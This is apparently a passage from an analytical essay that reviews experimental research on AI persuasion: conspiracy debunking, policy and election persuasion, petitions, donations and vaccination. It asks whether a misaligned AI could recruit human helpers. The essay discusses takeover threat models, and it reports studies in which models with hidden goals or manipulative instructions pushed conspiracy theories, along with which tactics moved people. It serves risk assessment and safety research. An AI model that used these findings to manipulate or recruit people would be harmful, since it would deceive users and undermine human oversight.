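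None of Tadepalli's examples is an attempt to recruit, since campaigns want votes and influence operations want readers. A serious attempt would involve months of contact with selected people, requests that grow over time, and a way to get the recruits to work together.

### Untried, unfinished and rare

Those who think AI can recruit committed followers can reply, first, that current systems mostly do not attempt it, although they are able to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted to persuade a user to join ISIS, produced both empathic and coercive arguments. The test measures whether a model attempts to persuade, not whether anyone would have joined.

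They can also reply that future systems may be far more capable. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, counts politics and persuasion among the advantages AIs could have over humanity. He expects AI research to speed up so much that a swarm of AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo argues that some strategies work only after they have been refined extensively on similar targets. No human has had enough data to do that, but an AI with access to millions of conversations might.

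Other participants in the LessWrong debate doubt that such practice will be cheap. Models learn about people mostly from text, so they may learn to predict what someone will do without learning how to change it. Training them on real people would be expensive, and practice on other AIs may not carry over to people. This is a bigger problem for recruitment than for opinions, because a developer can measure a change of opinion in ten minutes but has to wait months to find out whether a helper is reliable. Linch puts today's AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense that includes building relationships. He is moderately uncertain about this, and adds that experiments may not show everything the models can do.

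The strongest objection to the sceptics' case is that averages can hide a few devoted people. If one person in 10,000 became devoted to an AI, moving from 0 to 100 on an opinion scale, the average would rise by 0.01 points, which no experiment could detect. Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 participants. Even if they had followed every participant for a year and found no devotee, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, at the 95% confidence level. Among ten million users, that would be more than 4,000 people. The sceptics' first three premises are about what most people do, so they can't rule this out. The fourth still applies, because somebody would have to find these people and keep them working together.

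### Where the two cases part

| Point | The case for recruitment | The case against |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | An AI can talk to someone again before the effect wears off. | Effects fade, and every new conversation needs her attention. |
| Action | People act on advice from an AI that has served them well. | People do little about most of what they profess to believe, especially at a cost. |
| Attention | Users already come to AI every day. | They come for help with their own affairs and can leave. |
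| Commitment | Some people are ambitious or susceptible enough to keep going. | Such people are hard to direct, and most others drift away. |
| Contact over time | Months of use could give an AI as much influence as a close friend. | Months of use also give people time to catch its errors and hear other views. |
| Number of helpers | A few in the right places may be enough. | Large projects need many people, and many people attract notice. |

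## How far AI conversations change opinions, and for how long

The claim that AI conversations can have lasting effects goes back to a study of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs, so evidence would do little to change them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that believers had seldom met good evidence against their own version of a theory. Hardly anyone knows enough to answer every argument about both the Kennedy assassination and Covid-19, but a language model might.

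### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a three-round conversation with the model about their theory or about a neutral topic. In conversations about the theory, the model tried to refute the evidence the participant had given. These conversations took about eight minutes, and participants then rated the statement again.

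Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints one of these conversations. The participant believed that aliens had visited a Miami shopping mall, because so many police had turned up for what the media called a fight among teenagers. The chatbot replied that police often respond in force to trouble in crowded places, and that costumes or editing can make a video misleading. The participant objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by officers, yet nobody had been arrested. The chatbot suggested that the police might have questioned someone and let them go. The participant's belief rating fell from 78 to 12.

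Most people changed their minds much less. On average, belief fell by about 20%, or 16 points for someone who started at 80, and about one participant in four gave up the theory. In the first of the study's two experiments, the researchers surveyed people again after ten days and after two months. The effect was undiminished at two months, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered also fell.

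Participants also became more likely to say that they would unfollow people who spread conspiracy theories online, and more willing to argue with believers. These were stated intentions, and acting on either would require little of them.

In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued a formal warning to readers about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 participants in the main analyses, and kept their main conclusions. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI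 chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The immediate effect is therefore well supported. The evidence for the two-month result is weaker, because it comes from one experiment that began with 748 people.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory also affects what people believe about later events. They recruited people who suspected a plot behind the shooting of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, a debunking conversation with a model lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else. They later asked the same people about a new event. Two months after the July shooting, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and people in the debunking group had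 about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although participants scored 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

The Kirk conversations didn't change support for political violence either. Support was already at 12 out of 100 in the control group, so it had little room to fall.

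### Why the debunking works

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether AI changes minds because people enjoy talking to a friendly, patient model, or because they think a machine has no agenda. The researchers removed one element of the original conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a drop of 10.9 points. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief dropped by only 3.8 points.

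Nothing else the researchers changed made a detectable difference. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that they were about to have a debate. They also instructed the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, or to keep its replies short, which halved their length. Belief fell by 9 to 14 points in all these versions. However, the groups were small, and the experiment could reliably detect a change only if it removed more than half the effect, so friendliness or a neutral image may still contribute something.

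In a second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the participant's belief was about 79% as effective as the full conversation. Even among people whose friends and family mostly shared their belief, the conversation lowered it by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did.

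Other researchers also find that the content matters more than the speaker. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that the conversations reduce these beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* goes further, concluding that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

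### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuasion works only for the truth. If it did, a misaligned AI would have little use for it. The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, they used a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed the safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The gap between the two effects was small enough to be chance.

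The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but this would do little to protect people from a misaligned model, which could mislead them without being told to.

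The model was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people it argued out of a theory, but in only 7% of those it argued into one. The difference was much larger when participants wrote mock social media posts. Most of the people it misled came to think that the theory might be partly true, but were far from committed to it.

After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Correcting the claims was ethical, but it means the experiment can't show how long a false belief would last uncorrected. The two-month result is about people who gave up a conspiracy theory, so it doesn't show that a belief acquired from an AI lasts as well.

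Costello and colleagues also tested which traits made people easier to persuade. Those who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while those who used it more often were harder to move. Age, religion and politics made no reliable difference. The finding on frequent users counts against the argument that daily use will make people persuadable, though it is only a correlation. Frequent users may have seen enough errors to become wary, as participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did once they received feedback. A recruiter could benefit somewhat from selecting susceptible people, since the most movable quarter of participants moved about twice as far as the least movable quarter. But the recruiter would have to learn how people feel about AI, because age and politics would be of little use in identifying them.

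### Policies and candidates

Most political opinions are about what a government should do, which no fact can settle, but conversations with AI can still change them. In three British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, persuasive conversations shifted attitudes by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

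GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Larger models were also more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 points. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to stay limited to a few large companies.

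Giving models personal information about a participant made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases details such as age and party, which added less than half a point on average. These short profiles contain much less than a system could learn from a year of private conversations, and essays on AI risk often imagine a system with that kind of intimate knowledge. Still, the experiments give no sign that an AI persuades by finding the right psychological appeal for each person. Models instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those instructed to supply facts.

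Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States in 2024, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little new. That would fit Simon's argument that established views are the hardest to change, and a recruiter would have the same difficulty with anyone who already had firm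 loyalties.

### AI against expert persuaders

Whether these effects are large depends on how far people can shift opinions in the same conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with five groups of human persuaders in three experiments on British policy issues. The persuaders typed to strangers, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. All effects in the table are relative to a non-political chat with a model.

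| Persuader | Preparation | Attitude effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and did eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 pp |
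| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 pp |

In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and no one exceeded the AI average. The best, a debater who had been coached, reached 9.9 percentage points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

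These are strong results for text conversations between strangers. Most human recruiters soon get to know the people they are recruiting, and they often work face to face. The experiment does not show how an AI would compare with a friend, or with a charismatic organiser in the same room.

### More claims, more persuasion

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional fact-checkable claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

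The contest with experts shows the same pattern. An AI at full speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a debater, it made about 12, and its effect dropped by 4.2 percentage points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

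Thirteen groups is a small number, and groups that make more claims may differ in other ways, such as how well they know the subject. Limiting the AI was a randomised test, but it changed the speed and length of messages as well as the number of claims. *Just the Facts* seems to conflict with this test, since shorter replies cut the number of claims by about a third without detectably reducing persuasion. The two results are compatible if each extra claim adds less than the one before. On the logarithmic scale that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* uses for its comparison, cutting claims from 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion by only about a third as much as cutting them from 37 to 12. That is roughly 1.5 points, which *Just the Facts* was too small to detect.

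The claims also don't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. People could hardly tell which partners were making things up. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05.

Deliberate lying doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. Errors appear to be mainly a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

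Requiring an AI to tell the truth can weaken its case for a falsehood. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without that instruction. In about 15% of conversations, it stopped arguing for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it relied on facts that were true but only suggestive. The instruction left the model with fewer arguments to use, but may not have made listeners any better at spotting falsehoods.

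### How fast the effects fade

Two of these projects followed people's political opinions over time. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people one month after they talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the initial change in opinion remained, and in another, 42% did.

In a much longer follow-up to the experts' contest, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (about 10 months for most). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, or about 14% of its original size, though the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

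A difference that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness, because someone who moves a slider to please an experimenter has little reason to remember it the following year. The result also counts against the idea that AI persuades people with long, fast messages that they never think through. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade sooner, yet the AI's effect held up at least as well as the humans'. The estimates of what remained are too imprecise to say that it held up better.

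If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, it has a half-life, the time it takes to lose half its size. With an initial effect *E*₀ and an effect *E* after *t* months, the half-life is

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*E*₀ / *E*).

For the AI in the experts' contest, the half-life is 10 × 0.693 / ln(12.9 / 1.9), or about 3.6 months. At that rate, 83% of the effect should remain after one month. GPT-4o's effect had fallen to around 40% of its initial size by then, which implies a half-life of only about three weeks. But if the effect kept fading that fast, almost none of it would be left after ten months.

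The effect may fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, which would reconcile the figures. The table shows how much of an initial 12.9 pp effect would remain under three assumptions. For the one-month figure, it uses 39%, the midpoint of 36% and 42%.

| Months since the conversation | Constant rate that fits the ten-month result | Constant rate that fits the one-month result | Fast loss in the first month, slower loss afterwards |
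|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 pp | 12.9 pp | 12.9 pp |
| 1 | 10.7 pp | 5.0 pp | 5.0 pp |
| 3 | 7.3 pp | 0.8 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 10 | 1.9 pp | 0.001 pp | 1.9 pp |

In the last column, the effect loses 61% of its size in the first month and then has a half-life of more than six months. Most people could be drifting back to their old opinion while a few keep the new one, or everyone could be forgetting most of the arguments quickly and remembering one or two for much longer. The averages are the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a recruiter, because a few lasting converts would be more useful than many people with a slight leaning.

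The ten-month estimate is uncertain, but the discrepancy remains even if the true effect at ten months was only 0.4 percentage points. The half-life would then be two months, and 71% of the effect should have remained after one month.

The discrepancy could, however, come from combining two different projects. GPT-4o argued about partly different issues, with a range of instructions, while the experts' contest used newer models that all had instructions to supply information. The people who answered a survey after one month may also differ from those who answered after ten. Some participants in the contest discussed several issues, and a few discussed the same issue twice. News about a policy can also move opinions in the meantime, although it should affect the treatment and control groups about equally. Perhaps newer models have more durable effects, in which case the early loss in the contest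 may have been much milder than in the table. To settle the matter, researchers would have to survey the same people after a day, a week, a month and a year.

Barnes replied to the problem of fading that an AI only has to persuade someone to return before the effect fades. If a monthly conversation always added 12.9 pp and 39% of the total effect survived until the next one, the effect would level off at about 21 pp just after each conversation and 8 pp just before the next. That is much more than one conversation achieves, but it assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, and people may have heard the best arguments by then. Neither follow-up tested repeated persuasion on the same issue, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists it as a question for future research.

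### Why a dropped belief may last longer than a new opinion

In the conspiracy study, about 100% of the effect remained after two months, which is unusual compared with these figures. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 68% would have remained.

The difference may lie in what people learned. If someone's reason for believing that a Miami mall was full of aliens is that so many police came, the model can answer that reason directly. To return to her old belief, she would have to forget the answer or find another reason. The event is also over, so there may be little further news about it. By contrast, a person's view on building new homes depends on how she weighs rents against green fields. Even if the model gives her good arguments for building, she will keep hearing the other side's, in election leaflets for example, as long as the issue stays in the news, and these can change her view again.

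Research without chatbots offers some support for this. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an intensive training course that gave people a large volume of balanced evidence shortly before the 2024 US election. Beliefs about election integrity are closely tied to party loyalty, and earlier attempts to inform people had achieved little, but the course had lasting effects. This suggests that facts can produce durable change when there are enough of them and people engage with them properly.

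Costello and colleagues note that corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation have usually had modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. In their conspiracy study, participants chose the theory themselves and the model answered the reasons they had given, whereas participants in the political experiments did not choose the issue. The effects of answering a person's own reasons might last well on any subject, including housing. Nobody has yet compared a factual belief and a policy opinion using the same model, the same kind of participants and the same follow-up.

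If the explanation is right, it is of limited use to a recruiter. An AI could correct a false belief that kept someone from being recruited, such as a groundless suspicion that it was spying on them. But recruits also need a reason to act, which looks more like a policy opinion. It is a judgement that one thing matters more than another, and it can be challenged whenever circumstances change.

Neither kind of change requires the person to do anything more. A participant who lowers her belief in a plot from 80 to 64 is done once she moves the slider, and she can keep her new view for two months without doing anything. The same is true of someone who now thinks her town should keep its library. But suppose an AI moved her opinion by 13 points, and she therefore agreed to staff the library's desk every Saturday for a year. If her opinion faded as it does in the last column of the table, more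 than half of that change would be gone after four or five shifts, and something else would have to keep her coming for the remaining 47 or so.

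## Whether people act after an AI has persuaded them

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, to test whether a conversation with an AI can get people to act as well as change their opinions. A total of 14,779 British adults took part in the experiments, in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions.

### Signing a real petition

Each experiment used eight petitions, six of which appeared in both. They came from established organisations such as Compassion in World Farming, Refugee Action and the Woodland Trust, and their demands included better lives for mother pigs and the right to work for asylum seekers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one petition. In the treatment group, a model tried to persuade participants to sign their assigned petition, under instructions not to reveal this aim. These conversations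 took about seven minutes. Around a fifth of participants were in the control group and chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

After the chat, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could go on to a separate web page, where they entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Signing was quick, but it required people to put their names to a political demand and accept campaign emails.

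The conversations raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (about one extra signature for every eight conversations) and 19.7 in the second (about one for every five). Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some that used face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The effects in their own experiments were comparable and in many cases larger, though the earlier studies varied considerably.

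However, people in the control group hadn't discussed the petition before they saw it. Neither experiment included a leaflet or a human persuader, so some of the increase may come from spending seven minutes on the subject, regardless of the source of the arguments.

The first experiment measured three other kinds of behaviour. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The treatment group gave 8p more on average, and 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and the treatment group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

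The third task was the closest to work in either experiment. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned the organisation 3p. The treatment group made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, worth about 7p. Part of this small effect came from a petition on child poverty, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when that petition was excluded. With the petition included, the *p*-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5% of the time. The researchers tested six outcomes, and a strict correction for that would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. So there is only weak evidence that a chat makes people put more effort into a dull task, even a short one.

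### Why opinions did not predict signatures

The experiments also measured how much people supported the petition before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the models and instructions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures.

In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. For each condition, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The researchers preregistered this analysis only for the second experiment.

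Information drives most of the change in opinions, but models that supplied it did not get more people to sign than other models did. In the first experiment, models that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. They raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on opinion (*r* = 0.87), but not on signing (*r* = −0.15).

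In the second experiment, all eight strategies increased signing, though some had no detectable effect on opinions. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, and giving people facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2. Helping people make an if-then plan raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. Other strategies had the model stir up empathy and outrage, or ask people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.

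These results are easy to overinterpret because a correlation across 15 or eight conditions is very imprecise. The usual formula gives a range of −0.47 to 0.55 for the true correlation in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Both experiments could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

The conditions also differed little in how many signatures they got, which left little variation for opinions to predict. In the second experiment, the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. A test for differences among the strategies gave a value of 22, where chance alone would give about 7, so roughly a third of the variation may be noise.

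A correlation across conditions can differ from a correlation across people. Suppose two chatbots campaign for the town library. One raises support by 5 points and the other by 15, and each adds 20 petition signatures per hundred conversations. Across the two chatbots, opinion change doesn't predict signing. Yet within each group, the extra signatures could come from the people whose support rose most.

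Some evidence links individuals' changes in belief to their willingness to act. When Costello and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, people whose beliefs moved further also changed more in what they were willing to post about the theory online. The correlation was 0.41 when the model argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it.

The petition experiments therefore suggest that ranking models or instructions by how much they change opinions is a poor way to predict which will win the most signatures. They don't show that a person's opinions are irrelevant to what she does. For recruitment, this means that an AI's success at changing minds is not a reliable sign of its power to get people to act, and that an AI that is unremarkable at changing minds could still prompt small acts.

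### Mobilising people who already agree

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by their initial views, counting anyone who rated their agreement with the petition above 5 on a seven-point scale as a supporter. Signing rose mainly among supporters, while opinions moved mainly among the other participants. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

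Campaigners would say that the models persuaded one group and mobilised another. A simple threshold for acting would produce this pattern. Suppose a resident signs the library petition once her motivation reaches 70 out of 100, and a conversation adds 10 points to anyone's motivation. A supporter at 65 would rise to 75 and sign, but an opponent at 30 would rise only to 40 and not sign. An argument that works especially well on opponents would then raise average support a lot but add hardly any signatures.

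This is useful to campaigns with many idle sympathisers, but less useful to a misaligned AI whose goals few people share. The organisations in these experiments already had supporters and made demands that many people would endorse if asked. An AI without such support might present its task as part of a cause that people already believe in, such as animal welfare. It would then depend on helpers who were loyal to that cause and might leave if the task no longer seemed to serve it.

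The alternative is to create sympathisers first and mobilise them later. Neither petition experiment tested this, since each participant had one conversation.

### Raising money against professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested AI against human persuaders, which the petition experiments did not do. For a contest to persuade people to give to charity, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, plus prizes for the best. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

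The 2,888 participants each chatted with a canvasser, the AI, or a model that discussed a neutral topic. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p a person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (about 7p). More people gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated more.

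In this contest, information helped produce action. But these facts were about what a donor's own money would do, while the facts that did worst in the petition experiments were about the issue. Learning what 50p buys gives someone a reason to donate it, which facts about child hunger may not do even if they change what she thinks about poverty. This explanation is only partial, because the AI used no other strategy in the donation contest, so nobody knows whether another would have raised more.

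Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping participants plan the donation and drawing them into a commitment, although the model had instructions to do neither. The researchers note that people who felt convinced may have given the AI high marks for everything.

The canvassers had to type instead of talk and, as Linch objected, they were asking for tiny sums. AppcoUK had raised an average of about £36 from each Save the Children donor, and the contest can't show who would win with a request of that size. Participants had also just received the £1 from the experimenters, so giving it away was a token act, even though the money was real.

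In September 2026, about 4.5 months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 points more than those who had talked to a canvasser, and the true difference could plausibly be between −2.2 and 5.0 points. The AI's original lead was 14.7 points, so probably no more than about a third of it remained.

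The study could still have missed a small lasting effect, because its control group started with only 341 people. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up. Charities normally thank donors and ask them again, but nobody contacted these donors before the follow-up. The result suggests that one good conversation isn't enough to turn someone into a regular donor. It doesn't show what an AI could achieve by asking every month.

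### Beliefs, promises and money in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared the effects on belief and behaviour more widely in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or one between two food supplements.

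The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the riskier fund. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques like appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read one-sided arguments on cards instead of having a conversation. This is a stricter comparison than a chat about recycling, because the control group also read a case for one side.

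After rating their views again, participants faced two decisions. First, they could commit in principle by signing an anonymous petition about the policy or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser about their choice. Second, they could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

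The table compares the cards with the model when it was instructed to manipulate. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts. The belief column covers only people who initially disagreed with the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Switched sides | Committed in principle | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% with AI, 31% with cards | 40% with AI, 34% with cards | 15% with AI, 12% with cards |
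| Finance | 65% with AI, 35% with cards | 20% with AI, 17% with cards | 62% with AI, 52% with cards |
| Health | 55% with AI, 46% with cards | 21% with AI, 20% with cards | 11% with AI, 10% with cards |

People's beliefs changed in all three areas. Their behaviour changed less, and only two of the six behavioural differences were statistically significant. One was the increase in people staking money on their investment plan. But they did so hoping to gain, having learned that a replay of past markets might double or halve their stake. People who donated to a campaign group could not get their money back, and the increase in donors from 12% to 15% could have been due to chance.

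The other significant difference was in petition signing, and much of it may come from the change in beliefs. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so each person who switched to the model's side could then sign that side's petition. If nobody who started on that side left it, about 77% of the AI group and 69% of the card group ended up there. At the card group's rate of signing, that gap alone would account for about 4 points of the 7-point difference in signing. People who had just changed their minds do seem to have signed here, unlike in the British experiments, where signing rose mainly among existing supporters. But these signatures were anonymous, which required even less of people than signing with a name and email address.

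People were about equally likely to sign or donate whether or not the researchers asked the model to use manipulative techniques, which appeared in 30% of its replies on public policy when they asked and 9% when they didn't. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change beliefs and behaviour less, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals more when people were resisting. Still, the results provide no evidence that a recruiter would do better with emotional pressure than with ordinary argument.

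The countries differed on every measure, and India stood apart from the other two. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combine the AI and card groups, so they show how readily people in each country acted in the experiment, not how much the AI added. Even so, the differences are a reason not to apply British or American figures to the rest of the world.

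### What people would say in public

Recruits often have to tell other people what they believe, for example to bring in a friend. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this in an experiment with 1,272 Americans. Before and after a conversation about a conspiracy theory, participants wrote a social media post about it and said how likely they would be to share the post. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

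When a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised the share who would publicly support it by less than 9 points each, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro had no detectable effect. Public support fell with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories anyway.

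Debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post, even excluding conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, though the two changed private beliefs by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation. Someone may therefore think a plot is fairly likely but not want her colleagues to know.

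This would slow any movement that needed its members to spread a dubious message openly. It would hinder an AI less if the AI wanted discreet helpers or had found a respectable message.

### Getting a child vaccinated

Getting a child vaccinated takes more effort than giving a signature, because a parent has to make an appointment, take the child to it and, in some countries, pay. Two randomised trials have tested whether chatbots can get parents to have their children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer. The chatbot had a positive effect in one trial and no effect in the other.

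The positive trial took place in Shanghai and Anhui province in 2024, with 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes to either two weeks' access to a chatbot or the usual local health promotion. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of official information, including where to get the vaccine and how to book. Parents typically used it once, for about three minutes.

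By the end of the two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the control group (0.1%). The numbers were low partly because parents preferred a vaccine that often had a waiting list of six months or more. It also cost $183 a dose, compared with $48 for the Chinese vaccines.

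The chatbot didn't make parents more willing to vaccinate. At the start, 74% of the chatbot group and 72% of the control group said they were willing, and both figures then fell slightly. But parents in the chatbot group learned more about the vaccine, and 49% of them consulted a health professional about it, compared with 18% of the control group. The chatbot seems to have mobilised parents who were already willing, as in the petition experiments, though consulting a health professional takes more effort than signing a petition.

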